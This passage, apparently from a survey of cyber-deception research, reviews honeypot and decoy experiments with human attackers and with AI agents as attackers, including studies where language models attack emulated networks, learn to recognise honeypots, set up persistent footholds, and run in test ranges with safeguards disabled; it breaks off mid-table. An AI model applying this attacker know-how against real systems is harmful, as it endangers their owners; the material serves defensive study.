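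Predicting the attacker's behaviour reduced the loss by 16 against the avoidant attacker and by 10 against the enticed one. The evidence for these gains is modest, because they are about as large as the variation between training runs, and each version had only five runs. While the defender was still unsure of the attacker's type, it sometimes isolated and restarted the same machine repeatedly, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld tested only the two types they had trained on, and neither type learns or pretends to be the other.

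In small enough games, a defender can test a policy against every attack in the model. The policy's exploitability is how much worse it does than the minimax strategy when each faces an attacker who responds perfectly to it. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* to test whether language models can decide where to place honeypots when machines leave a network. Solving the game again after every departure is slow in large networks, and a trained model might be faster.

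Spreading the honeypots evenly at random had an average exploitability of 480. Putting them on the most central connections scored worse, at 636, because an attacker can predict the placement and go around it. None of the ten fairly small models that Sayed and colleagues tested without special training did better than the even spread, but five of the six they trained on solved games did, and the best scored 217. The models' averages leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Recomputing the solution each time scored 9, so in networks small enough to solve, the trained models still left a capable attacker a good deal to exploit.

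## Experiments with human attackers

To list attacker types or fit a model to past attacks, researchers need some evidence of how people behave when a network may contain deception. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which security professionals or students play the attacker. The largest, *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), recruited more than 130 professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses.

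### The Tularosa study

The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned participants about deception. The simulated company network had 50 real machines. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but supported nothing else, so every attempt to break into one failed. The full warning was "There may be deception on the network." Participants worked alone for a day, playing a group that already had a foothold in the network and wanted to learn as much as possible about valuable targets.

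*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants. EternalBlue, in the table, is a well-known exploit for a Windows flaw that the researchers left open on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
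| Successful exploits reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who stole valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Participants who faced decoys sent a quarter less data to real machines than those without decoys (p = 0.022), set off about half as many EternalBlue alerts there (p = 0.014) and reported fewer successful exploits of any kind (p = 0.011). Ten per cent of them stole valuable files, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The last difference is just short of significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

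Part of the effect is dilution, since anyone with one day to explore 100 machines instead of 50 will reach fewer of the real ones. Participants also seem to have been unable to tell decoys from real machines. Half the machines were decoys, and 52 per cent of the commands that contained an address targeted one, close to what random choice would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

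The decoys worked even better as alarms. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This was an easy test, though. Half the addresses belonged to decoys and a single message to one triggered an alert, so an ordinary scan was enough. An intruder who logs in with stolen credentials and avoids scanning might go much longer without touching a decoy.

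The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of significant results suggests. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made all their planned pairwise comparisons but reported only the significant ones, for lack of space, so readers cannot judge how many of these might be due to chance. The paper also gives p-values below 0.01 for commands aimed at real machines and for use of a stolen administrator account, but the accompanying test statistics imply values of about 0.03. The case for decoys is still good, because keystrokes, network traffic and participants' own reports all support it.

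### What the warning changed

Among participants who faced decoys, those who had read the warning targeted twice as many decoys in their main attack tool as those who had not (3.4 against 1.7, p = 0.004). They also set off their first decoy alert sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21 (p = 0.035). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning led them to look for the deception, and one participant complained of wasting a lot of time doing so.

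However, only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others (p = 0.004). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress. It could also mean that the warned participants were more careful, but the researchers reject this explanation because the group kept triggering decoy alerts all day. They also count more attacks on decoys as wasted effort, so results in either direction would have supported their hypothesis.

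The researchers conclude that decoys work even when attackers know about them, and may work better. The first claim is better supported than the second. Among participants with decoys, the warning made little difference to the number of successful exploits reported. The drop in EternalBlue alerts looks large, but the significant result they report compares the group with decoys and a warning to the group with neither, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

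The warning was also vague, so these participants knew much less than a fully informed attacker would. They didn't know how many decoys there were or how they worked. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect the defence to be less effective against attackers who know details such as which product is in use and where the decoys are. In their earlier pilot studies, participants who knew specifically to expect decoys began more slowly, whereas the vaguer warning in the main study seems to have made people hurry.

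Without a warning, many participants didn't treat failure as evidence of deception. The group with decoys but no warning received 3,015 messages that an EternalBlue attack had failed, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the pilot studies, where participants blamed their tools and themselves before they doubted the network.

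### Believing in decoys that aren't there

The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on performance. Some of the warned participants blamed deception that didn't exist, and one described the network as "filled with deception". As a group, they reported fewer successful exploits and stole fewer files than the control group, but set off almost the same number of EternalBlue alerts.

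Despite this result, belief alone could still hinder an attacker. In the control group, 26 per cent stole valuable files, compared with 14 per cent of those who had only the warning. If those were the true rates, an experiment with groups this small would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

The warning may also have done too little to convince participants that deception was present. At the end of the first day, participants described whether they thought it was, and the researchers coded their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was clearly higher with decoys (3.60) than without (2.19). The difference between participants who were warned (3.21) and those who were not (2.58) was not significant (p = 0.125). These figures cover only about 65 people, but they suggest that the decoys aroused more suspicion than the warning did. Ferguson-Walter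 and colleagues add that the simulated network lacked the accidental mess of a real one, which a suspicious attacker might mistake for a trap.

Reeves and Ashenden (2025), in *It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You*, used a more definite warning. They asked ten people with experience of offensive security work to plan a route to full administrator control of a simulated network, then falsely told them that some of its accounts and machines were decoys and asked them to plan again. Four of the ten could not name a specific route the second time. For the other six, the average route grew from 6.7 to 7.7 steps, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). One participant had been pleased to find what looked like a default administrator account, but after the warning thought it might be a trap.

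No participant in this study planned twice without hearing about decoys, so some of the change could come from having to make a second plan. Six decoys placed using a Stackelberg game in which the attacker always takes a shortest path would have caught every planned route, both before and after the announcement. With fewer than six, the same decoys would have caught fewer routes after the announcement than before it.

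### Moonraker

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested deception inside individual machines without warning any of the participants. The researchers recruited 59 computer specialists from one company and told them they were evaluating a training course. The participants had two and a half hours to steal a list of running programs from a machine that controlled industrial equipment. For 29 of them, hidden software interfered with their commands. It listed two machines that didn't exist, falsely reported successful connections to them, replaced one copied file with another, delayed a scheduled task by five minutes and corrupted the final file.

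In the control group, 63 per cent of participants completed the task. Significantly fewer of the 29 deceived participants did (p = 0.012). The number was probably about nine, judging from how many people were in the comparison of completion times. The deceived participants who finished took 106 minutes on average, after Shade and colleagues subtracted the five-minute delay, compared with 76 minutes in the control group (p = 0.033). Seven more deceived participants reached the last step without doing everything required, and may have thought they had succeeded. When asked directly, only 41 per cent of the deceived group said they thought the system had tried to deceive them.

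Another result is doubtful. Shade and colleagues report that 67 per cent of the control group's key commands worked, compared with 55 per cent of the deceived group's. They give a p-value of 0.013 for this difference, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17.

Moonraker supports the finding that unannounced deception slows people down, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false belief. A corrupted file is an obstacle even to an attacker who knows what happened. To separate the effect of the obstacle from that of the false belief, the experiment would have needed a third group whose commands failed with accurate error messages. The participants were also easier to stop than skilled intruders would be. Almost three quarters had no experience of this kind of attack, and the rules barred them from tools that the software could not intercept. Shade and colleagues concluded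 that future tests need expert participants.

### Computed masks against random ones

*An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN* (Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues, 2020) tested masks computed with a modified version of the Cyber Deception Game. Fifteen people faced the computed masks and 15 faced random ones. In each of five rounds, each participant scanned 12 machines, then chose one to attack and an exploit to use. They scored points only if the exploit matched the machine's true configuration.

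The researchers gave participants the value of each configuration and a table showing how many machines with each look had each true configuration. Participants therefore knew as much as a fully informed attacker, but still had to work out how to use that information.

People who faced the computed masks chose a working exploit more often than people who faced random ones (p = 0.10) but earned fewer points (p = 0.43). Neither difference is significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the computed masks work better. With 15 people in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation.

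Participants tended to prefer exploits that were likely to work, even when a riskier one had a higher average payoff. In the first round with computed masks, the most popular target had the lowest expected value available, 2 points, but an attack on it was certain to succeed. On average, people in both groups earned less than a rational attacker would have. The algorithm limits what an attacker gains from the best available choice, and many participants didn't make that choice. Later models of risk-averse attackers are designed to exploit this preference for likely success.

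*Decoys in Cybersecurity* tested 48 people on a network of 20 honeypots and 20 real machines. The disguises that drew more attacks to honeypots made no significant difference to the attackers' total scores. Participants could also spend about ten seconds on a tool that estimated whether a machine was deceptive. According to the instructions, the tool was only 50 per cent reliable. If that means it was right half the time, it was no better than guessing, and a rational attacker would have ignored it. But more than half the participants said it affected their choice of target.

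People can also be harder to deter than a model predicts. Cranford (2020) describes a Stackelberg scheme in which the defender mixes true and false claims that a target is guarded. Against a perfectly rational attacker, this works better than sending no signals. But Gonzalez, in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, reports that people playing attackers in an online game attacked far more often than perfect rationality would predict. A defence that uses just enough decoys or bluffs to make a rational attacker withdraw may therefore fail to deter people. This finding is compatible with the caution in the masking experiment, where participants chose which machine to attack and had no reason to stay away altogether.

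### Testing a computed equilibrium

Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, combined a capture-the-flag contest with a Markov game, in which the players' actions affect which situation they face next. Eighteen participants tried to break into up to three vulnerable programs and read a hidden text, the flag. Each program had either no defence, a filter for known attacks, or a honey-patch, which repairs the flaw but sends anyone who tries to exploit it to a honeypot with a fake flag.

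| Defence | Times used | Real flag captured | Fake flag captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Filter | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

None of the people who captured a fake flag realised it was fake until the researchers told them. One of them then escaped from the honeypot.

Bhambri and colleagues had first solved the game with an expert's estimates, which gave attackers a 40 per cent chance of capturing the real flag despite a honey-patch. When they replaced these with success rates based on the contest, the recommended strategy barely changed. For a defender who cares about later stages, the probability of honey-patching the first program rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The defender's expected payoff after trapping an attacker there was slightly lower than under the expert's estimates.

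The participants supplied success rates for the model, but the study doesn't test whether people choose as the equilibrium predicts. The attacker in the model decides which program to attack next, whereas the participants all had to attack the programs in the same order.

In *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021) tested an equilibrium strategy on real intruders. In late 2018 they put honeypots online and leaked the passwords to attract people instead of automated attacks. Under their model's equilibrium strategy, a honeypot allows a command, blocks it or replies with an insult, each a third of the time. The honeypot that did this held intruders for an average of 330 seconds over 14 sessions, while an ordinary one held them for an average of 423 seconds over 149 sessions. Fourteen sessions are too few to show that the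 equilibrium strategy was worse. The model also predicted that intruders would always attack, but in about a third of the sessions on the ordinary honeypot they logged in and did essentially nothing.

### Experiments that try to trigger biases

Since 2023 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has funded ReSCIND, a 45-month programme to exploit attackers' biases for defence. IARPA wants "sensors" that detect a bias from an attacker's activity and "triggers" that activate or strengthen it, and it tests both in controlled experiments with cyber experts. Some of the studies are small, such as the work on loss aversion and base-rate neglect listed in IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets*, in which 34 participants each did two one-hour tasks. MITRE (2025) describes the first phase's capture-the-flag evaluation, in which three of the four challenges were meant to elicit biases.

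Recent results on triggering attackers' biases are mixed. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) studied people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. One of their two challenges significantly drew attackers away from real weaknesses and into dead ends.

The GAMBiT project gave attackers more time. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days. A later paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), reports that triggers measurably changed attackers' behaviour. A trigger aimed at loss aversion had a particularly strong effect, leading attackers to choose fast but risky options that wasted their time. However,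 *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found that neither expertise nor experimental condition significantly predicted which techniques attackers used. Both findings could be true, since a trigger might waste attackers' time without changing their techniques.

It is also hard to prove that a bias caused a particular action. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias explains why participants in the Tularosa study kept repeating failed exploits. But exploits often fail on real machines too, so trying again can be sensible. A convincing test has to show that the behaviour changes when the trigger for the bias is present, as the newer experiments are meant to do.

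### Why persistence is harder to test

These experiments test attacker intelligence better than attacker persistence. Moonraker's attack exercise lasted two and a half hours, and the main part of the masking experiment lasted less than 90 minutes. The Tularosa participants had a day on each network, although more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more.

A fixed session also prevents the experiment from measuring how much time and effort participants would spend before giving up, because someone who would have left a real network after an hour still has to stay until the end of the day. No one in the Tularosa study faced a live defender who might evict them, so participants lost only time by hunting for decoys, whereas a real intruder could lose access or be identified.

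The Tularosa design did include something close to a returning attacker. On the second day, the control group met decoys for the first time, the groups that had decoys on the first day no longer had them, and nobody received a warning. Comparing the two days could show whether attackers stay suspicious after the deception ends, but the effects on performance described above come from the first day. Participants also met a new version of the network on the second day, so they could not use everything they had learned on the first.

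Schneider and colleagues probably saw one real intruder return. Nine sessions on one of their honeypots came from the same address and used the same software. The intruder tried to install a program for mining cryptocurrency, then to delete the whole system, and later to protect it with a firewall. When the honeypot blocked a command or replied with an insult, the intruder usually repeated the command. The intruder was persistent but apparently not very perceptive, and the researchers learned nothing useful from the extra commands.

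Reeves and Ashenden's participants expected more capable attackers to behave differently. One said such attackers might give up and find an easier target, and that a really sophisticated one might buy the decoy product an organisation uses and study it before attacking. Attackers in an experiment that lasts a day or two don't have time to do that.

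## Experiments with automated and AI attackers

Researchers can run an automated attacker against the same network many times from the same starting point, and can set exactly how much time or money each attempt may use. The results for persistence are therefore clearer than in experiments with people, although a script or language model may respond to deception quite differently from a person.

### Perry: scripted attackers in emulated networks

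Singer, Saquib and colleagues built a system that runs attacks and deceptive defences on networks of 20 to 50 virtual machines (*Perry*, 2025). They tested 55 combinations of attacker, defence and network, usually with five runs each. One network copied that of Equifax, the credit agency from which intruders stole the records of an estimated 143 million Americans in 2017. Another was based on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier.

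Their five scripted attackers differ in what they know and how they move:

- The Equifax attacker breaks into web servers, uses the passwords it finds there and takes data from the databases.
- The DarkSide attacker, modelled on a ransomware group, spreads as widely as it can before it steals anything.
- The depth-first attacker follows each new lead as far as it goes before trying another.
- The targeted attacker starts with leaked information about the network and heads for the most valuable machines.
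- The persistent attacker keeps one infected machine in reserve. If it loses another machine, it breaks in again from the reserve, and it does not repeat what it already tried there, such as using a decoy password.

Each attack could last up to 75 minutes, and Singer and colleagues recorded failed attackers as having taken the full time. Because of this limit, even the persistent attacker persists only by returning to machines it has lost.

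Three of the defences are static. The first scatters honeypots, the second adds decoy passwords that open nothing, and the third, called layered deception, uses decoy passwords that open honeypots full of fake data. The fourth is reactive, which Singer and colleagues call "stateful". It restores any machine that touches a decoy from a clean copy, which removes the intruder from that machine.

Static decoys mostly delayed the attackers, who still had time to try every route. Only layered deception held off some depth-first and persistent attackers until time ran out, and those attackers might have succeeded with a longer limit. The reactive defence stopped many attackers outright. These results agree with the simple formulas for choosing a defence, in which an attacker who makes enough attempts gets past static decoys but not permanent eviction.

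The delay depended heavily on the attacker. In the Equifax network, layered deception slowed the Equifax attacker by 49 per cent but the targeted attacker by only about 3 per cent. The targeted attacker went straight to the databases and touched decoys only after it had stolen everything, so an alarm on those decoys would also have come too late.

The targeted attacker's reliance on leaked information was also a weakness. It has a lot of information but, like the other attackers, always treats that information as true. In the Colonial Pipeline network, a defender who leaked a false map slowed it by 54.5 per cent on average. Moving the decoys to the part of the network that controls physical equipment increased the slowdown to a factor of 3.2, but it also made less important machines easier to reach.

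Singer and colleagues also tested layered deception with software that monitors each machine for any use of a decoy. The table shows the average percentage of goals each attacker achieved over three runs.

| Network | Attacker | No deception | Layered deception | Layered deception with close monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Depth-first | 100 | 86 | 3 |
| Equifax | DarkSide | 100 | 99 | 0 |
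| Colonial Pipeline | Depth-first | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Colonial Pipeline | DarkSide | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Enterprise | Depth-first | 66 | 66 | 6 |
| Enterprise | DarkSide | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Star | Depth-first | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Star | DarkSide | 33 | 32 | 0 |
| Chain | Depth-first | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Chain | DarkSide | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Monitoring alone would not stop an attacker from reaching its goals, so the defence in the last column presumably also removes the intruders it detects. The defence was much less effective in the Colonial Pipeline network, where attackers still reached 40 to 60 per cent of their goals.

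The last row is an exception to the rule that static decoys only delay an attacker. Delay can defeat an attacker with a deadline, but only if the attacker leaves the theft until last. The DarkSide attacker steals data only after it has tried to infect every machine. In the chain network, where each machine holds the password to another, the decoys may have delayed it long enough that time ran out before it stole anything.

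Scripted attackers don't change their methods when a defence works, so Singer and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, as an attacker. The model issued commands and read the results, and they ran it ten times against each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which it stole data | Commands aimed at decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static | 0 of 10 | 92% |
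| Layered | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Reactive | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The decoys clearly kept the model occupied, but it is much less certain that they protected the data, because the model usually failed without them. An attacker with a true success rate of 20 per cent would have about an 11 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. A stronger attacker would be a better test, because the decoys would have more successes to prevent.

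### Attackers who know what honeypots look like

Most early experiments gave language models no help in recognising deception. *Rouxii* measured the effect of such help. An automated penetration tester, built for the study, ran with three reasoning models on eleven network set-ups over twelve rounds and produced 1,544 attack reports. Two groups of runs used the same models, tools and networks. The only difference was that the prompt in one group also explained what known signs of honeypots meant.

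The attackers correctly identified 19 per cent of the honeypots without that explanation and 97 per cent with it. The rate rose most for honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, from 11 to 97 per cent. The attackers wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7 per cent of the time. Without the explanation, two existing attack tools did about as badly as the attackers had.

The evidence appeared almost equally often in both groups, but the unprompted models did not see it as a sign of deception. Participants in the Tularosa study's pilots made a similar mistake when they blamed their tools.

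A signalling game shows how much an attacker's ability to recognise honeypots matters to a defender. In the earlier illustration with payoffs of 4 and 6, an attacker without a detector withdraws when honeypots exceed 40 per cent of the network. Suppose an attacker has a detector that mistakes 0.7 per cent of real machines for honeypots, and attacks every machine except those it identifies as honeypots. If it recognises 19 per cent of honeypots, the defender can deter it completely by raising their share of the network to 45 per cent. If it recognises 97 per cent, the defender needs a share of 96 per cent, which few organisations could consider.

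The prompt in *Rouxii* was much more specific than the Tularosa study's one-sentence warning. It covered the open-source honeypots actually in use, so the prompted models were almost fully informed about those products. A general suspicion of traps would probably help less, and this prompt might also help less against unfamiliar honeypots. But many defenders run familiar ones. *Rouxii* cites an internet-wide scan of 7,605 honeypots, 27 per cent of which had not been updated for at least 31 months.

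An attacker who recognises a honeypot may also go on to attack it. *Rouxii* reports flaws that let an attacker disable one common honeypot and make another return false information. The researchers notified the maintainers before submitting the paper. A defender who relies on a honeypot to detect attacks therefore has to secure the honeypot itself.

An attacker with a limited budget has to decide what to do about machines that might be honeypots. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, using 8 honeypots and 12 vulnerable real machines. Their attacking agent skips machines that look fake and ranks the rest by how genuine they seem, how serious their weaknesses are and how much text the language model has already processed in attacking them. After it gets into a machine, it reconsiders whether the machine is real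 and moves on if it now suspects a honeypot.

Xie and colleagues conclude that this approach lets an agent spend its budget effectively among honeypots. The approach penalises machines on which the agent has already spent a lot, although a fully rational attacker would consider only how much more each machine will need. The penalty may still be a useful rule of thumb for an agent that can't tell how much that is.

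The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. The defender is passive, so a honeypot only wastes the agent's processing and never leads to eviction. The rules of the test network also created a sharp difference between honeypots and real machines, which the agent's detection tools could use. Defenders who set the same rules for both would remove that advantage.

### What decoy credentials add to ordinary security

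Decoys may look effective only because a defender who installs them also fixes real weaknesses. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of decoys from the effect of fixes using a simulated records service, whose real weakness was a debugging page that leaked a working access key.

In a first trial, the attacker was a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Ghifiardi ran it once with static decoys and once with decoys that reacted to visits. Both times it ignored the decoys, read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests. A single run without decoys failed because the model kept trying the wrong address.

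The main experiment ran 60 sessions with a smaller model of 4 billion parameters. The leak stayed in place in 20 sessions and was removed in another 20. In the remaining 20, a decoy key replaced the real one, and any client that used the decoy lost access for 15 minutes.

| Condition | Sessions in which the model exported records | Sessions in which the defence blocked the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left in place | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
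| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the weakness prevented the thefts and that the decoy helped detect the intruder. This is a fair reading, but the experiment could not have shown any extra prevention from the decoy, because removing the leak already reduced the thefts to zero and the model had only eight requests to find another way in. A decoy might prevent more thefts in a network with a second weakness, because the defender could block the intruder before it found the second weakness.

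The decoy's position appears to have made a large difference. In the first trial, the model could take the real key without passing a decoy. In the main experiment, a decoy replaced the real key, and the model used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions. The comparison is only suggestive because the two trials used different models and tasks, but it fits the result from attack graphs that a detector at a bottleneck works regardless of what the attacker knows about its position.

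Ghifiardi also ran small groups of attacking agents alongside one legitimate agent. In one run, the legitimate agent already had a valid key but fetched the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost access. Software agents that try whatever seems useful weaken CISA's argument that any use of a decoy credential strongly suggests unauthorised activity. A brief block on one client, as in this experiment, limits the harm from such a mistake.

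### Decoys that respond to the agent

A decoy that never changes gives an agent time to find a way around it. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that adds decoys as the agent explores. The paper first tests six common deception tactics against six language models. It then trains a small language model on records of attacks to design decoys that suit the agent's path so far, so that each step leads the agent further from the real target.

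*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no attack on a real target succeeded against *AgentSnare* in up to three attempts at each of 15 tasks. It contrasts this with AgentTrap, which places decoys next to the vulnerable part of a web service and reduced attackers' success rate from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. In both systems the agent can still reach the real weakness, so the protection lasts only while the agent pursues the bait instead.

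Roh and colleagues tried to remove that dependence. Before any attack, two language-model agents study a web application and plan decoy pages and fake credentials for it. When a visitor touches a decoy or sends an obvious attack to a part of the application marked as risky in the plan, the system treats the visitor as an attacker and sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which has its own fake secret. Roh and colleagues call the plan static because the decoys stay the same during the attack, but the switch to the copy makes the defence reactive.

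The deception was tested against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attacker had one run per task with deception and, as a control, one run against the same applications without it.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real targets compromised, no deception | Real targets compromised, with deception |
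|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with deception on the first set of tasks were invalid, so the zero there is based on 31 runs. The new tasks matter most, because the designers had already watched Opus attack the original 40 tasks. The prompts also told both attackers, in every condition, to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts.

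The exploits often still worked. In about half of the runs with deception, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real application stayed safe. ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with deception. In five of those 30, its report correctly labelled something else as a decoy, so spotting one decoy evidently did not make it check everything else.

A second version of the defence used a language model to create new decoys during the attack and applied stricter rules for identifying attackers. These changes made no significant difference. The simpler version had already reduced ARTEX's successes to zero, which left little to improve, and Roh and colleagues changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the new decoys.

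An attacker can still do damage with the requests it sends before the system identifies it, and in one of Opus's five successes the real secret got out that way. The experiment gave each attacker its own connection, so the system always recognised it. On the open internet, a persistent attacker could keep returning under new identities, each time starting with access to the real application. If every new identity had the same 12.5 per cent chance of success that Opus had on its first attempt, an attacker using ten would have a 74 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would be lower if most of the plans had no gap to find, and higher for any application whose plan had a serious gap.

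Decoys can also help a defender identify a returning attacker. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require a visitor to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before they grant its request. The writing and other clues let them identify, with about 90 per cent accuracy, which of 15 language models was attacking. Models instructed to give a false name still left useful evidence. A defender might use this to estimate an attacker's type during the attack, although two unrelated criminals may use the same model.

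### Keeping a foothold

An agent that can get into a network cannot necessarily stay there. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately tests the ability to stay, which security engineers call persistence. In each of its 203 tasks, the agent starts with limited access to an already compromised machine and has to set up a lasting foothold. Depending on the task, the test then cancels the original password, restarts services or reboots the machine, and checks whether the foothold still works.

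Chen and colleagues tested five models and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. With the same supporting software, success rates ranged from 27.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 42.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Different software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 44.8 per cent, but that figure leaves out 22 tasks that the software's safety rules blocked every time.

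Most failures came early. GLM-5.2, for instance, wrote a valid script or settings file in 58.6 per cent of tasks but got the operating system to accept it in only 43.3 per cent. Footholds that worked usually lasted. With the common software, 29 to 48 per cent of tasks produced a working foothold, depending on the model, and at least nine in ten of those also passed the later tests.

This is a problem for a defender who relies on eviction. A password change or a restart would have left most of these working footholds in place, whereas a reset in FlipIt returns control to the defender. Perry's reactive defence is more thorough because it restores the whole machine from a clean copy, but Perry's persistent attacker could still come back from the machine it held in reserve.

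On 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also switched on security controls, such as a requirement that software carry a valid digital signature. The success rate fell to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. None of these controls was a decoy, so the drop is evidence for ordinary hardening. It is still unknown whether an agent trying to keep its access would trigger decoys more often than one that steals data and leaves.

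### Many cheap attempts

An attacker's willingness to keep going depends partly on the price of another attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In spring 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. A defence that stops most single attempts can therefore be poor against a persistent attacker.

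The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $100 could therefore make one attempt with Opus or 84 with DeepSeek, though a cheaper model may not get as far in each attempt.

These prices apply to ranges that, AISI notes, had no active defenders at that time and no penalty for setting off alerts. An attacker that loses its access after touching a decoy has to break in again as well as buy more tokens.

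### AISI's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time.

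| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models began on a machine with access to the network but no account on its Windows systems, and they had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

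The conditions were easier than in a well-defended company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the researchers had disabled the models' safeguards against such use. Zorz adds that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The machines ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion.

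Even so, the result means that defenders can no longer make the common assumption that an automated attacker is a crude script that persists without understanding. Both Astra models worked for many hours and changed their approach as they learned. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in CyberPersistBench but never solved Zero Energy, which suggests that the benchmark's figures already understate what the newest models can do.

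The other assumption is that a little extra work will exhaust an attacker. The larger of Perry's two figures for layered deception in the Equifax network is a 49 per cent slowdown. If decoys slowed GPT-6.2 Astra by that much and its cost rose in proportion, a typical run would take 23 hours and cost about $250. That would deter only an attacker who expected to gain very little. The extra seven and a half hours could still help a defender, but only one who has noticed the attack and can use the time.

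Zero Energy provides almost no evidence about deception. The protections that Zorz lists do not include decoys, and nobody would have responded to a decoy's alarm. The attackers also had no reason to be careful, since they could scan and experiment for hours without risking eviction. A model that explores this thoroughly might touch a decoy within minutes, or it might use the same skill to recognise one. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models in the same network with no decoys, with static decoys and with decoys that trigger eviction, and let evicted attackers try again.

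## What a game model can and cannot guarantee

In the three-machine masking game, the best masks limit a fully informed attacker's expected gain to 6. Other results in the field are averages over simulated networks or best defences against one particular attacker. A defender can rely on some of these results much more than others, though they can look alike in a paper.

### Four kinds of claim

The table lists the claims from strongest to weakest. As before, L(d, a) is the defender's loss, and d* is the strategy the model recommends.

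| Claim | What it states | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
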